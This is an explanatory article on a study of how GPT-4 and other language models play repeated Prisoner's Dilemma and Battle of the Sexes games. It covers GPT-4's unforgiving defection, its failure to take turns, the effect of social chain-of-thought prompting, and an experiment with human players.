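# "Playing repeated games with large language models": the study by Akata, Schulz and colleagues

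## What was tested, and what counted as playing well?

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 generally earned more points than the other players in ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. They also reported that in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to end up in the same place but have different favourites, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and failed to take turns.

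A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it is given. These models increasingly interact with people, and with each other, over many exchanges, and Akata, Schulz and colleagues studied how they behave when they do. Their method comes from behavioural game theory, a part of economics. Classical game theory works out what a rational, selfish player would do, and behavioural game theory measures how far real players depart from that when they play simple games for points. In the repeated games used here, the same two players meet round after round and can see what happened earlier, so a player can respond in round 3 to what the other did in round 2.

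### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeatedly

The simplest games have two players with two options each, which gives four possible outcomes. Game theorists call them 2 × 2 games and write them as a payoff matrix, a small table of the points each player gets in each outcome. The study used this matrix for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with player 1's points first in every cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
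|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 8 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, since it gives player 1 more whatever player 2 does. The matrix is symmetric, so the same holds for player 2.

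Two players who follow their dominant strategies get 5 points each. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium: each is a best response, earning at least as much as the alternative given what the other player chose. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems on games of this kind, uses this definition. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 8 points to 10 by defecting alone.

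The dilemma is that mutual cooperation yields a joint payoff (the sum of both players' points) of 16 a round, while every other outcome yields 10. An equilibrium of mutual defection isn't necessarily bad for the players. *GT-HarmBench* gives the example of Deadlock, a game in which mutual defection is also the only equilibrium but no other outcome would be better for both players.

When both players know which round is the last, backward induction leads to defection in every round, even though repetition lets a player punish an earlier defection. In round 10, no later round remains in which to reward or punish anyone, so the players face the one-shot game and both defect. In round 9, they know that both will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*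 (2026) gives a formal proof for a related game in which one player can give up some payoff to help another. The proof relies on the fact that a player's expected return from later rounds does not depend on the present choice, so the player only has to compare present payoffs.

So two perfectly rational players who each know the other is rational would score 50 points each over ten rounds, when they could have scored 80 each by cooperating. The result depends heavily on what the players believe about each other, such as whether one expects the other to use a well-known strategy like tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every round after that.

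If a partner defects only in round 5 and otherwise cooperates no matter what happens, a tit-for-tat player defects once, in round 6, then goes back to cooperating and finishes with 74 points. A grim-trigger player defects from round 6 to the end and finishes with 82, because this partner never retaliates. The two players' combined score is 148 with tit-for-tat and 124 with grim trigger.

Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, defecting in all ten rounds earns 10 points once and 5 points nine times, for a total of 55. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 82. So although constant defection is the equilibrium of the ten-round game, it does poorly against a partner that reciprocates.

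The argument from the last round also works only if the players know which round is last. If another round always follows with some probability *p*, two grim-trigger players can sustain cooperation. With the study's payoffs, continued cooperation earns each player 8/(1 − *p*) points on average. Defecting earns 10 points now and 5 in each later round, for an average total of 10 + 5*p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good whenever *p* is 0.4 or more.

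Backward induction predicts constant defection only if the players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) initially judged its models' cooperation against this prediction, although the models saw only the number of the current round and were not told that the game would end after 15. The second version of the paper withdrew the comparison. Akata and colleagues told their models the number of rounds, so the prediction applies to their main experiments.

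### How a language model plays ten rounds

Akata and colleagues turned the payoff matrix into sentences. In the prompt, the text that a model receives, they explained that the model was playing a game repeatedly with another player, that it could choose between Option J and Option F, and that the two would play ten rounds in total. They then gave the points for each of the four outcomes in a separate sentence. They kept the description bare and used the letters J and F throughout because words such as "cooperate" and "defect" could have steered the choice. A model trained on enough game theory might still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from its numbers.

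The prompt ended with the current round number, a question about which option the model chose, and the start of an answer for the model to complete. The model added one token (the small unit of text a language model produces at each step), in this case a single letter, so it could not write out any reasoning first.

The other player received a matching prompt with the points stated from its own side, and neither saw the other's choice before making its own. After each round, the researchers added a line to both prompts giving each player's choice and points, then asked the question again. The models themselves did not change between rounds, so this record contained all the information a model had about its partner's play. The final score was the unweighted sum of the points from all ten rounds.

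The researchers set temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each token, to 0, so that the model always took the most probable answer. The same prompt should then produce the same letter every time. A single ten-round game between two models therefore shows what the pair does under that wording, but it reveals little about how close the decisions were, because a model that put 51% on F would give the same answer as one that put 99% on F.

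The researchers also wrote simple programmed players for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one always cooperates, one always defects, and a third, the defect-once partner, defects in round 1 and cooperates after that. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players each stick to one option, and a third, the alternating partner, switches every round.

### The preprint and the article

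The study has two versions with the same title but different players. The preprint, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (May 2023), tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which played against each other and against programmed strategies. The May 2025 article tested five models: GPT-4, OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It adds an experiment in which 195 people played against GPT-4.

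All five models were well behind the frontier by the time the article came out. The researchers also tried several smaller open models but left them out of the main experiments, because those models picked whichever option the prompt named first more than 95% of the time. This is a useful check on the remaining five, because a model with that habit can look like it is consistently cooperating or defecting, depending only on the order of the options.

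### Six families of games

Before studying the two famous games, Akata and colleagues had the models play nearly all types of 2 × 2 games. If each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) without ties, twelve patterns of payoffs are possible for each player, and combining them gives 144 games. The study sorts the games into six families using the scheme in Bruns's *From Tragedy to Win-win* (2018), which groups them by what the players get at equilibrium.

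In win–win games, a quarter of the 144, both players get their best outcome at equilibrium. In second-best games, both get their second-best. Biased games, which include the Battle of the Sexes, give one player the best outcome and the other the second-best. In unfair games, one player gets the best and the other only the second-worst. In cyclic games, every outcome leaves one of the two players preferring to switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma family, self-interest leads both players to an outcome that is worse for both than another available one.

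The article reports 1,224 games, which equals 136 different games times the 9 ordered pairings of three models. It repeats this figure although five models would make 25 pairings. The second column below shows the number of different games in each family, calculated by dividing the family's count by nine. The scores are taken directly from the article.

| Family | Games | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Claude 2 | text-davinci-002 | Llama 2 |
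|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | 36 | 0.992 | 0.972 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.915 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 7 | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.731 |
| Unfair | 19 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.641 |
| Cyclic | 18 | 0.806 | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Biased | 44 | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| Second-best | 12 | 0.763 | 0.692 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.486 |
| Overall | 136 | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.697 |

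GPT-4 leads in every family of games, though sometimes narrowly, as in biased games, where it beats Claude 2 by 0.004. Across all the games, its advantage over Claude 2 is statistically significant but small, with a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 0.20, compared with 0.70 over text-davinci-002.

### What the score rewards

Each score is the number of points a player won divided by the number it would have won if both players had chosen what was best for that player in every round. A score of 1 means the partner always made the best choice for the player, even if the partner earned fewer points as a result.

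This makes the families hard to compare, because their equilibria yield different scores. The article's sample matrices use payoffs from 1 to 4. With those payoffs, two players who settle at the equilibrium of a second-best game each get 3 points per round, a score of 0.75. GPT-4 scored slightly more than that in second-best games, at 0.763, although this was its lowest score for any family. At equilibrium in a biased game, one player gets 4 points and the other 3, which gives an average score of 0.875 across the two roles. GPT-4 scored only 0.798. Its shortfall in biased games is therefore better evidence of trouble with coordination than its lower score in second-best games. GPT-4's partners may have caused some of that shortfall, since either player can prevent a coordinated outcome.

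In the canonical Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can win at most 10 points in each of ten rounds. Reaching that maximum, which scores 1.0, requires exploiting a partner by defecting in every round while the partner always cooperates. Steady mutual cooperation scores 0.8 and steady mutual defection 0.5. "Playing well" here means individual gain, and the article explicitly describes the models' good results as good "by their own individual reward".

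The games against the programmed player that always cooperates show how much the choice of measure matters. Claude 2 defected in nine of the ten rounds and scored 98 points, leaving its partner with 8. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, and both players scored 80. Claude 2 therefore did better on the study's measure, 0.98 to 0.80, even though the two players in its game earned only 106 points combined, compared with 160 in GPT-4's game.

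## Why did GPT-4 never forgive a single defection?

GPT-4 cooperated throughout with the programmed player that always cooperates, but it stopped cooperating once a partner had defected. Against the defect-once partner, which never retaliates, it cooperated in round 1 and then defected nine times in a row. Akata and colleagues had included this partner to see whether a model would resume cooperating once the other player did.

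### GPT-4's eight matches

The heat maps in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* show defection rates and scores for every pairing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 faced three programmed players, the four other models and a copy of itself. Claude 2's score in the last row can be calculated from GPT-4's score and number of defections.

| Opponent | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points | Opponent's points |
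|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Always defects | 9 | 45 | 55 |
| Defect-once partner | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 83 | 23 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 43 | 63 |

GPT-4 cooperated in round 1. The prompt for that round contains nothing about the opponent's play, so at temperature 0 GPT-4 should open the same way in every match. It never defected against opponents that never defected, even in round 10. The totals against text-davinci-003 fit a game in which both players cooperated in round 1, text-davinci-003 defected in round 2, and GPT-4 defected from round 3 to the end, even though text-davinci-003 cooperated in seven of those eight rounds.

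GPT-4's play looks like grim trigger, but its game against Claude 2 doesn't quite fit. GPT-4 cooperated three times in that game and scored 43 points, which is only possible if Claude 2 also cooperated in one of those rounds and defected in the other two. So GPT-4 must have cooperated at least once after seeing a defection. When the two models swapped seats, Claude 2 scored 68, so GPT-4 must have cooperated in three rounds in which Claude 2 defected. The article's statement that GPT-4 "permanently shifts to defection" after one bad round is true of the defect-once match, but too strong for all its play.

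Akata and colleagues say GPT-4 scored well because it mostly defected, but in these eight matches it defected in only 33 of 80 rounds. They also report that it played better than the other players, by a statistically significant but modest margin (Cohen's *d* of 0.33). GPT-4 earned 581 points in total, compared with an average of 490 for the other seven players, but the player that always defects earned 640 and Claude 2 earned 631.

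Constant defection did so well because three of the eight opponents (Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and the programmed cooperator) never defected, no matter what the other player did. The constant defector scored 100 points against each of them, while GPT-4 scored only 80.

The other models responded to the defect-once partner in quite different ways:

| Model | Rounds in which it defected | Model's points | Partner's points | Joint payoff |
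|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 72 | 82 | 154 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 72 | 82 | 154 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Claude 2 | 8 | 88 | 18 | 106 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The older text-davinci-003 retaliated once and otherwise cooperated, as a tit-for-tat player would. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never retaliated, but they also cooperated for ten rounds with the player that always defects, so "forgiving" is probably the wrong word for them. GPT-4 earned the most for itself, but it and its partner had the lowest combined payoff.

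### When lasting retaliation pays

Against the partner that defected only in round 1, GPT-4 cooperated in that round and got 0 points, while the partner got 10. GPT-4 then defected in each of the other nine rounds, earning 10 points a round for a total of 90, while the partner cooperated and got nothing. If GPT-4 had forgiven the defection at once and cooperated from round 2, both players would have earned 8 points in each of those rounds. GPT-4 would have finished with 72 points instead of 90, and the partner with 82 instead of 10.

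Now suppose the partner defects by mistake in round 1 and then plays tit-for-tat. If GPT-4 defects from round 2 on, it again gets 0 points in round 1 and 10 in round 2, because the partner copies GPT-4's round 1 cooperation. From round 3 the partner copies GPT-4's defections, so both players get 5 points in each of the remaining eight rounds and finish with 50. If GPT-4 forgave immediately, it would still earn 72 points and the partner 82.

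If GPT-4 also played tit-for-tat against such a partner, retaliating once for each defection, the two would take turns defecting and both would again finish with 50. GPT-4 could avoid this cycle by defecting in round 2 and then cooperating whatever happened. It would lose round 3 to the partner's retaliation but finish with 66.

Lasting retaliation scores 90 points against a partner that never retaliates and 50 against one that plays tit-for-tat, while forgiving scores 72 against either. If a player must choose between these two plans after round 1 without knowing which partner it faces, retaliation has the higher expected score as long as the chance of facing the tit-for-tat partner is below 45%.

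A player could also find out which partner it had by defecting in round 2. Both partners cooperate in that round, but only the tit-for-tat partner defects in return in round 3. By round 4, GPT-4 had seen its partner cooperate straight after a defection, decent evidence that more defection would go unpunished.

GPT-4's other matches suggest that it was reacting to the defect-once partner's defection more than calculating that it could exploit a harmless player. The programmed cooperator was just as harmless, and GPT-4 never took advantage of it. Against the constant defector and text-davinci-003, too, GPT-4 defected only after the other player had. This response happened to be profitable against the defect-once partner.

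### The equilibrium defence

When both players know which round is last, backward induction leads to defection in every round. Akata and colleagues grant this, and say that GPT-4's continual defection is the equilibrium policy in their ten-round game. They criticize it for lowering the joint payoff. On this view, GPT-4 played correctly for a selfish player, and "unforgiving" is just a description of that play.

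This defence doesn't explain why GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, since a player following backward induction defects from the start. GPT-4 also kept cooperating to the end with any player that did the same. In round 10 of those matches, it could have gained 2 more points by defecting, with no risk of punishment, but it still cooperated.

GPT-4's play resembled grim trigger, a strategy suited to games with no fixed end. This game had ten rounds, and grim trigger is not an equilibrium strategy when the players know which round is last. The best reply to a grim-trigger player is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 82 points instead of the 80 from cooperating throughout. Two grim-trigger players would each gain by switching to that reply, so their strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium.

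Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. Never forgiving a defection might still have been sensible if GPT-4 had adapted its play to the length of the game. People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely, because they have more future cooperation to lose.

The researchers conjecture that GPT-4 may lack the mechanisms for backward induction and long-term planning. They suggest that its training to predict the next token leads it to focus on the immediate context, so it defaults to defecting when a situation is uncertain.

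The first half of this is plausible, although a model might be able to work backwards from round 10 when it writes out its reasoning and still fail to do so when it can answer with only one letter.

The second half fits the results less well. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, when it had the least information about its partner. The other models were also trained to predict the next token, yet text-davinci-003 returned to cooperation with the same partner and Llama 2 never stopped cooperating. Next-token training alone can't explain why GPT-4 behaved differently.

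### Changing the wording

A simpler possibility is that something in the prompt caused the behaviour. To test this, Akata and colleagues replayed the match against the defect-once partner with many versions of the prompt. They randomised the order of the two options, replaced the letters F and J with other pairs, and labelled the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In further checks, they added two cover stories, stated an explicit goal, described the payoffs in words instead of numbers, and ran longer games.

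In all but two of the variations of order, letters and units, both players cooperated in at most one of the ten rounds (a rate of 0.1). The two exceptions both used coins. The highest possible rate was 0.9, because the partner always defected in round 1.

The letters F and J and the order of the options therefore didn't cause the behaviour. GPT-4 also remained reluctant to forgive in the longer games, where forgiveness has more time to improve its score. But the two exceptions call for some caution. Counting the payoffs in coins or dollars doesn't change their relative sizes, so the structure of the game can't explain why GPT-4 cooperated more in those two versions. The researchers conclude that no particular characteristic of the prompts was responsible for the reluctance to forgive. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4 was unforgiving under nearly all the wordings that left its information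 about the partner unchanged.

### Telling GPT-4 about its partner

GPT-4 might have kept defecting because it didn't recognise that the other player had gone back to cooperating, or it might have recognised this and defected anyway. To distinguish between these explanations, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate.

GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. This earns 5 points in round 1 and 10 in each later round, for a total of 95, the highest possible score against this partner. The partner gets 5. With full information about the pattern, GPT-4 no longer cooperated even in round 1, so a lack of that information was not the only thing preventing cooperation.

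This doesn't show that GPT-4 had worked out the pattern in the original match, because reading a description of a partner's strategy is easier than inferring the strategy from a few rounds of play. GPT-4 cooperated with the programmed cooperator after seeing it cooperate round after round, but when a prompt stated that a partner would cooperate in all rounds except one, GPT-4 defected for the extra points. The prompt guaranteed that the partner would keep cooperating regardless of what GPT-4 did, which a record of past rounds could not guarantee.

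But GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers told it that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. The preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that this happened in round 3. The researchers reasoned that a player who knows mistakes are possible can treat a single defection as an error and forgive it.

If GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, defected in round 2 and cooperated from round 3 to the end, both players finished with 74 points. Text-davinci-003 reached the same result without the hint. GPT-4 scored 16 points fewer than in the original match, and its partner scored 64 more.

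The partner's program was the same, including its defection in round 1, and the new sentence changed only how GPT-4 could interpret that defection. GPT-4's unforgiving play was therefore not a fixed disposition. However, the sentence may also have worked as a hint, since people who mention that others make mistakes are usually asking for patience.

### How people respond to possible mistakes

The idea for the second prompt came from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), in which Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money at a Harvard laboratory. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted about eight rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last.

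In most sessions of this experiment, the computer actually reversed each chosen move with a probability of 1/8. In others, the probability was 1/16 or zero. Players knew the probability and learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's, so a partner's defection might have been deliberate or accidental.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguished leniency, which means continuing to cooperate right after a partner's first defection, from forgiveness, which means punishing the partner and later returning to cooperation. The table compares the sessions with the highest reward for cooperation, in which a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8. The first two rows show how often players were lenient or forgiving when they had the chance.

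| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Forgiveness | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share of players using grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |

Both kinds of patience were more common when mistakes were possible, although the difference in leniency between no errors and an error rate of 1/8 was only marginally significant. People were also somewhat more patient when errors were rarer, which Fudenberg and colleagues left as a question for later work. FORRT's entry on the experiment in an atlas of replications, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one attempt to repeat it, in 2016, and records it as successful.

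In games without errors, people weren't especially forgiving either. They returned to cooperation on only 19% of the occasions when they could have, so GPT-4's refusal to do so is not very different from human play. GPT-4 differed more from people in leniency. People let a first defection pass 42% of the time even when they knew it was deliberate, whereas GPT-4 retaliated immediately against the defect-once partner. The sentence about mistakes made GPT-4 forgiving but not lenient, since it still cooperated again only from round 3.

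People had a good financial reason to be patient. With an error rate of 1/8, the computer reversed at least one of the two players' moves in about 23% of rounds, so an accident would typically end cooperation between two grim-trigger players within a few rounds. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn against the mix of strategies people actually used. With the highest reward for cooperation, grim trigger earned 24.0 points a game and constant defection 21.0. A strategy that punished only after two defections in a row earned 29.7.

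This advantage depended on cooperation bringing a large enough benefit. When cooperating meant giving up 2 points to give the partner only 3, no cooperative equilibrium existed, and constant defection earned the most. Fudenberg and colleagues also argue that people were lenient mainly for strategic reasons. The amount people gave away in a separate game, where one player divides money with another, didn't predict how lenient they were.

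The same strategic reason doesn't apply to GPT-4's game, which had a known last round. The possibility of mistakes doesn't change the backward induction, because defection still earns more in round 10. The partner also never retaliated, so GPT-4 didn't need to forgive it to keep it cooperating. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that the human games had no fixed end, and describe GPT-4's response as similar to that of people. The change in behaviour was similar, but forgiveness could only lower GPT-4's earnings, not raise them as it could for people.

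## Why did GPT-4 fail to take turns, and did a different prompt help?

GPT-4 was as inflexible in the Battle of the Sexes as it had been with the partner that defected only once. Continuing to defect against that partner earned it points, but its inflexibility in the Battle of the Sexes lowered its score.

### A game with two good outcomes

In the story behind the game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, with player 1's points first:

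| | Player 2: football | Player 2: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, because a player who switched alone would drop to 0. Player 1 prefers the football equilibrium and player 2 the ballet one, and they cannot discuss which to choose.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If player 1 picks football with probability *p*, player 2 earns an average of 7*p* from football and 10(1 − *p*) from ballet. These are equal when *p* is 10/17, so each player picks its own favourite about 59% of the time. They meet in about 48% of rounds, and each earns an average of about 4.1 points per round. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) gives the general formula for this average as *hl*/(*h* + *l*), where *h*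 and *l* are the higher and lower payoffs from meeting. A player would do better by always going along with the other's favourite, which earns 7.

Taking turns gives each player 8.5 points a round on average. Unlike cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it remains stable when the players know which round is last, because each round of turn-taking is an equilibrium of the single game. Neither player gains by deviating, even in round 10.

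In 1957, Luce and Raiffa expected people playing the game to settle on alternation "after some preliminary jockeying". Lau and Mui explain that the prospect of taking turns makes the jockeying milder, because a player who gives way now will get its favourite next time. In their model, which has no fixed end, very patient players with the study's payoffs would insist on their own favourite about 52% of the time until they first chose the same option, compared with 59% without the prospect of turns.

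People often take turns, but not always. In *Learning to Alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2018), 20 pairs at Caltech played a version of the game for 40 rounds. When they met, one player got 15 and the other got 9. Players could also choose values between the two options. By the end, 40% of pairs were alternating, 30% had settled on one player's favourite and 30% had done neither. The pairs that alternated started in round 8 on average, so many of them might not have done so in a ten-round game. But GPT-4 had an easier task, because its partner alternated from the start.

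### What insisting cost

The alternating partner opens with the other player's favourite. When GPT-4 was player 1, the partner therefore chose football in the odd rounds and ballet in the even ones, whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 chose football in all ten rounds.

| GPT-4's play | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football every round (what it did) | 5 | 50 | 35 |
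| Alternating with the partner | 10 | 85 | 85 |

In each even round, GPT-4 got 0 when it could have had 7, for a total loss of 35 points. Its partner lost 50.

The wording of the prompt made no difference. Akata and colleagues varied the order of the options, the letters and the units, and GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the two players matched in exactly half the rounds. They also tried cover stories about a cooking competition and a collaborative project. When they gradually changed the payoffs to make ballet GPT-4's preferred option, it switched from always choosing football to always choosing ballet.

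GPT-4 could give way in other matches, though. The heat maps in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* show that as player 1, facing a programmed player that always chose ballet, it chose ballet in six of the ten rounds. It scored 42 points, but would have scored 70 by giving way throughout. One possible reason for the difference is that the alternating partner chose GPT-4's favourite every second round, so GPT-4 never had a run of failed rounds.

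Simple learning can produce the same behaviour. A player that repeats whichever choice has earned the most points so far would stay with football, which had earned 10 points in half the rounds, and might never try ballet. To take turns, a player has to give up an option that has just succeeded. Andalman and Kemp (2004) note in *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes* that standard learning models can't account for the alternation seen in people.

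GPT-4 also gave way to some opponents more often than to others that made the same choices. As player 2, it faced four opponents that chose football in every round. It matched the programmed football player and Llama 2 in no rounds, text-davinci-002 in one and text-davinci-003 in six. At temperature 0, the same rules and history should have led to the same choices. GPT-4's behaviour with the alternating partner is better established, because it recurred in every variation of the prompt.

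GPT-4 still outscored the other players on average (Cohen's *d* of 0.28), partly because insisting on its preferred option worked against some of them. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 chose football in every match, as either player. GPT-4 therefore scored the maximum 100 against both as player 1, but 0 against Llama 2 as player 2.

### Could insisting have been sensible?

A stubborn player can do well if its partner gives in. This happened when ordinary GPT-4, as player 1, played against a version of GPT-4 that predicted its partner's move before choosing. Both chose football in all ten rounds, and ordinary GPT-4 scored 100 points to the other's 70.

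People sometimes insist on their preferred outcome too. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied a Battle of the Sexes in which the two payoffs from meeting were fairly close. Players coordinated less well when they were told each other's measured intelligence, because the higher-intelligence players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

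With the study's payoffs, insisting for ten rounds earns 100 points if the partner gives way from the start and 50 if it keeps alternating, while taking turns earns 85. Insisting therefore earns more on average only if the partner is more than 70% likely to give way.

A player could also insist on football once or twice to test the partner. In round 2, the player loses 7 points by insisting if the partner chooses ballet. If this persuades the partner to choose football from then on, the player gains 3 extra points in each of rounds 4, 6, 8 and 10, for a total of 12. By round 6, only rounds 8 and 10 are left to improve, so the player can gain only 6 points, less than the 7 lost by insisting. GPT-4 still insisted in rounds 6, 8 and 10. If it expected ballet in those rounds, it couldn't have gained enough by changing its partner's mind to justify its choices.

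Human players do accept short-term losses to teach their partners, but they are often teaching them to take turns. Cason, Lau and Mui (2012), in *Learning, Teaching, and Turn Taking in the Repeated Assignment Game*, studied 192 students playing a related game about sharing a good and a bad fishing spot. Pairs that took turns most often began with one player accepting the bad spot in the first round and the other accepting it in the second. Players who had already taken turns successfully with someone else were more likely to make the first concession to a new partner. GPT-4's alternating partner opened similarly, by choosing GPT-4's favourite option.

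However, that partner could not learn, so playing against it shows whether GPT-4 adapts to a regular pattern within ten rounds, but not whether GPT-4's insistence would have worked on a person or a more flexible model. A fixed program is also a limited model of human turn-taking, because people can adjust if they start out of step. When two copies of the alternating partner played each other, each opened with the other's favourite, and they never chose the same option in any of the ten rounds.

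### Predicting the pattern without using it

GPT-4 might have kept choosing football because it hadn't noticed that the other player was alternating. To check, Akata and colleagues asked it to predict that player's next move. In one test, GPT-4 was still a player in the game. In the other, it was an outside observer reading the record of a match between two players, which came from its own match with the alternating partner.

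GPT-4 predicted the partner's choices correctly from round 5 onwards as a player and from round 3 onwards as an observer. These figures may slightly overstate how early it noticed the alternation. The partner chose football in every odd round, so always predicting football would also have been right in rounds 3 and 5. The first correct predictions that required noticing the alternation were in round 6 as a player and round 4 as an observer. Either way, GPT-4 had identified the pattern with several rounds left to play.

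Akata and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could predict the pattern but did not act on it. However, the original prompt asked GPT-4 only for its own choice, so the model may have chosen football without predicting that the other player would choose ballet, even though it could make that prediction when asked.

### Social chain-of-thought

The researchers then made the prediction question part of the game, asking it before GPT-4 chose its move. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model produces intermediate steps before its answer, often improving its reasoning. They called their version social chain-of-thought (SCoT) because the intermediate step concerns another player.

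In each round, GPT-4 receives the usual rules and history and predicts which option the other player will choose. It then considers the outcomes of its possible actions, given that prediction, and chooses one.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the second step is easy because the best reply is always to match the other player's predicted choice. If a player expects the other to choose ballet, they can expect 7 points for choosing ballet and 0 for choosing football. Predicting correctly is harder, but GPT-4 could already do it by the middle of the game.

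With SCoT, GPT-4 alternated from round 5 according to the article, or from round 6 according to the preprint of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. Both may describe the same play, since the partner chose football in round 5 and GPT-4 did not have to switch until round 6. The article's heat maps show that GPT-4 chose football seven times and matched its partner in eight rounds, which fits GPT-4 choosing football in the first five rounds and then alternating. GPT-4 earned 71 points and its partner 65, compared with 50 and 35 without SCoT.

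SCoT also helped GPT-4 play with a partner programmed to always choose ballet. As player 1, GPT-4 matched this partner in nine rounds instead of six and earned 63 points instead of 42. But a player that always matches the choice it predicts will give way to any partner that insists on its own preference, which is how GPT-4 without SCoT scored 100 points against GPT-4 with SCoT.

The improvement against the alternating partner disappeared when GPT-4 was player 2. With SCoT, it matched the partner in only three rounds, fewer than random choices would produce on average, and could have earned at most 30 points. Without SCoT, it matched in five rounds as player 2 and earned at least 35 points. The article's example of successful alternation has GPT-4 as player 1, so it shows that SCoT can produce turn-taking, but not that it does so reliably.

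### Playing against people

To see whether SCoT would help with human partners, Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in random order. One group played ordinary GPT-4 in both games, and the other played GPT-4 with SCoT.

The researchers told participants that they might be playing a person or an artificial agent, but every opponent was GPT-4. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting. They received £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their points. After each game, they guessed whether their opponent had been human.

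The table shows the estimated effect of SCoT on each outcome. The article describes its regression estimates as standardised, so β should not be read as a number of points.

| Outcome | β | 95% interval | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: participant's score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | < 0.001 |
| Battle of the Sexes: both chose the same option | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | < 0.001 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: participant's score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.64 |
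| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperated | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Participant guessed "human" | 0.54 | 0.05 to 0.42 (as printed) | < 0.001 |

SCoT clearly helped in the Battle of the Sexes. Players share 17 points whenever they match and get nothing otherwise, so more matching always raises their joint payoff. But more matching doesn't necessarily mean more turn-taking, because players also match if one gives way every time. The article analyses the participants' own scores, which could have risen partly because GPT-4 conceded more often, as it did against insistent opponents in the games between models.

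In the Prisoner's Dilemma, SCoT slightly increased joint cooperation but had no detectable effect on participants' scores. The Bayes factor for the scores was 0.2, which means the data were about five times as likely if SCoT made no difference than if it did. But the interval is wide enough that SCoT could have moderately raised or lowered scores.

It isn't obvious why SCoT increased cooperation. Defection is the dominant strategy in a single round, so a selfish player should defect regardless of what it expects the other player to do. A prediction could matter to a player that wants to cooperate with cooperators or is thinking about later rounds. The rate of joint cooperation also depends on people's choices, so the increase may not have come entirely from GPT-4.

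Participants were more likely to think that the SCoT version was human, but the statistics reported for this result are inconsistent. The estimate of 0.54 lies outside its interval of 0.05 to 0.42, which is identical to the interval for joint cooperation and suggests a copying error. The reported *z* value of 8.31 would imply an interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.67. But the Bayes factor of 17.6 seems far too small for that *z* value, given that the coordination result has a Bayes factor of 13.4 with a *z* of only 3.59. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

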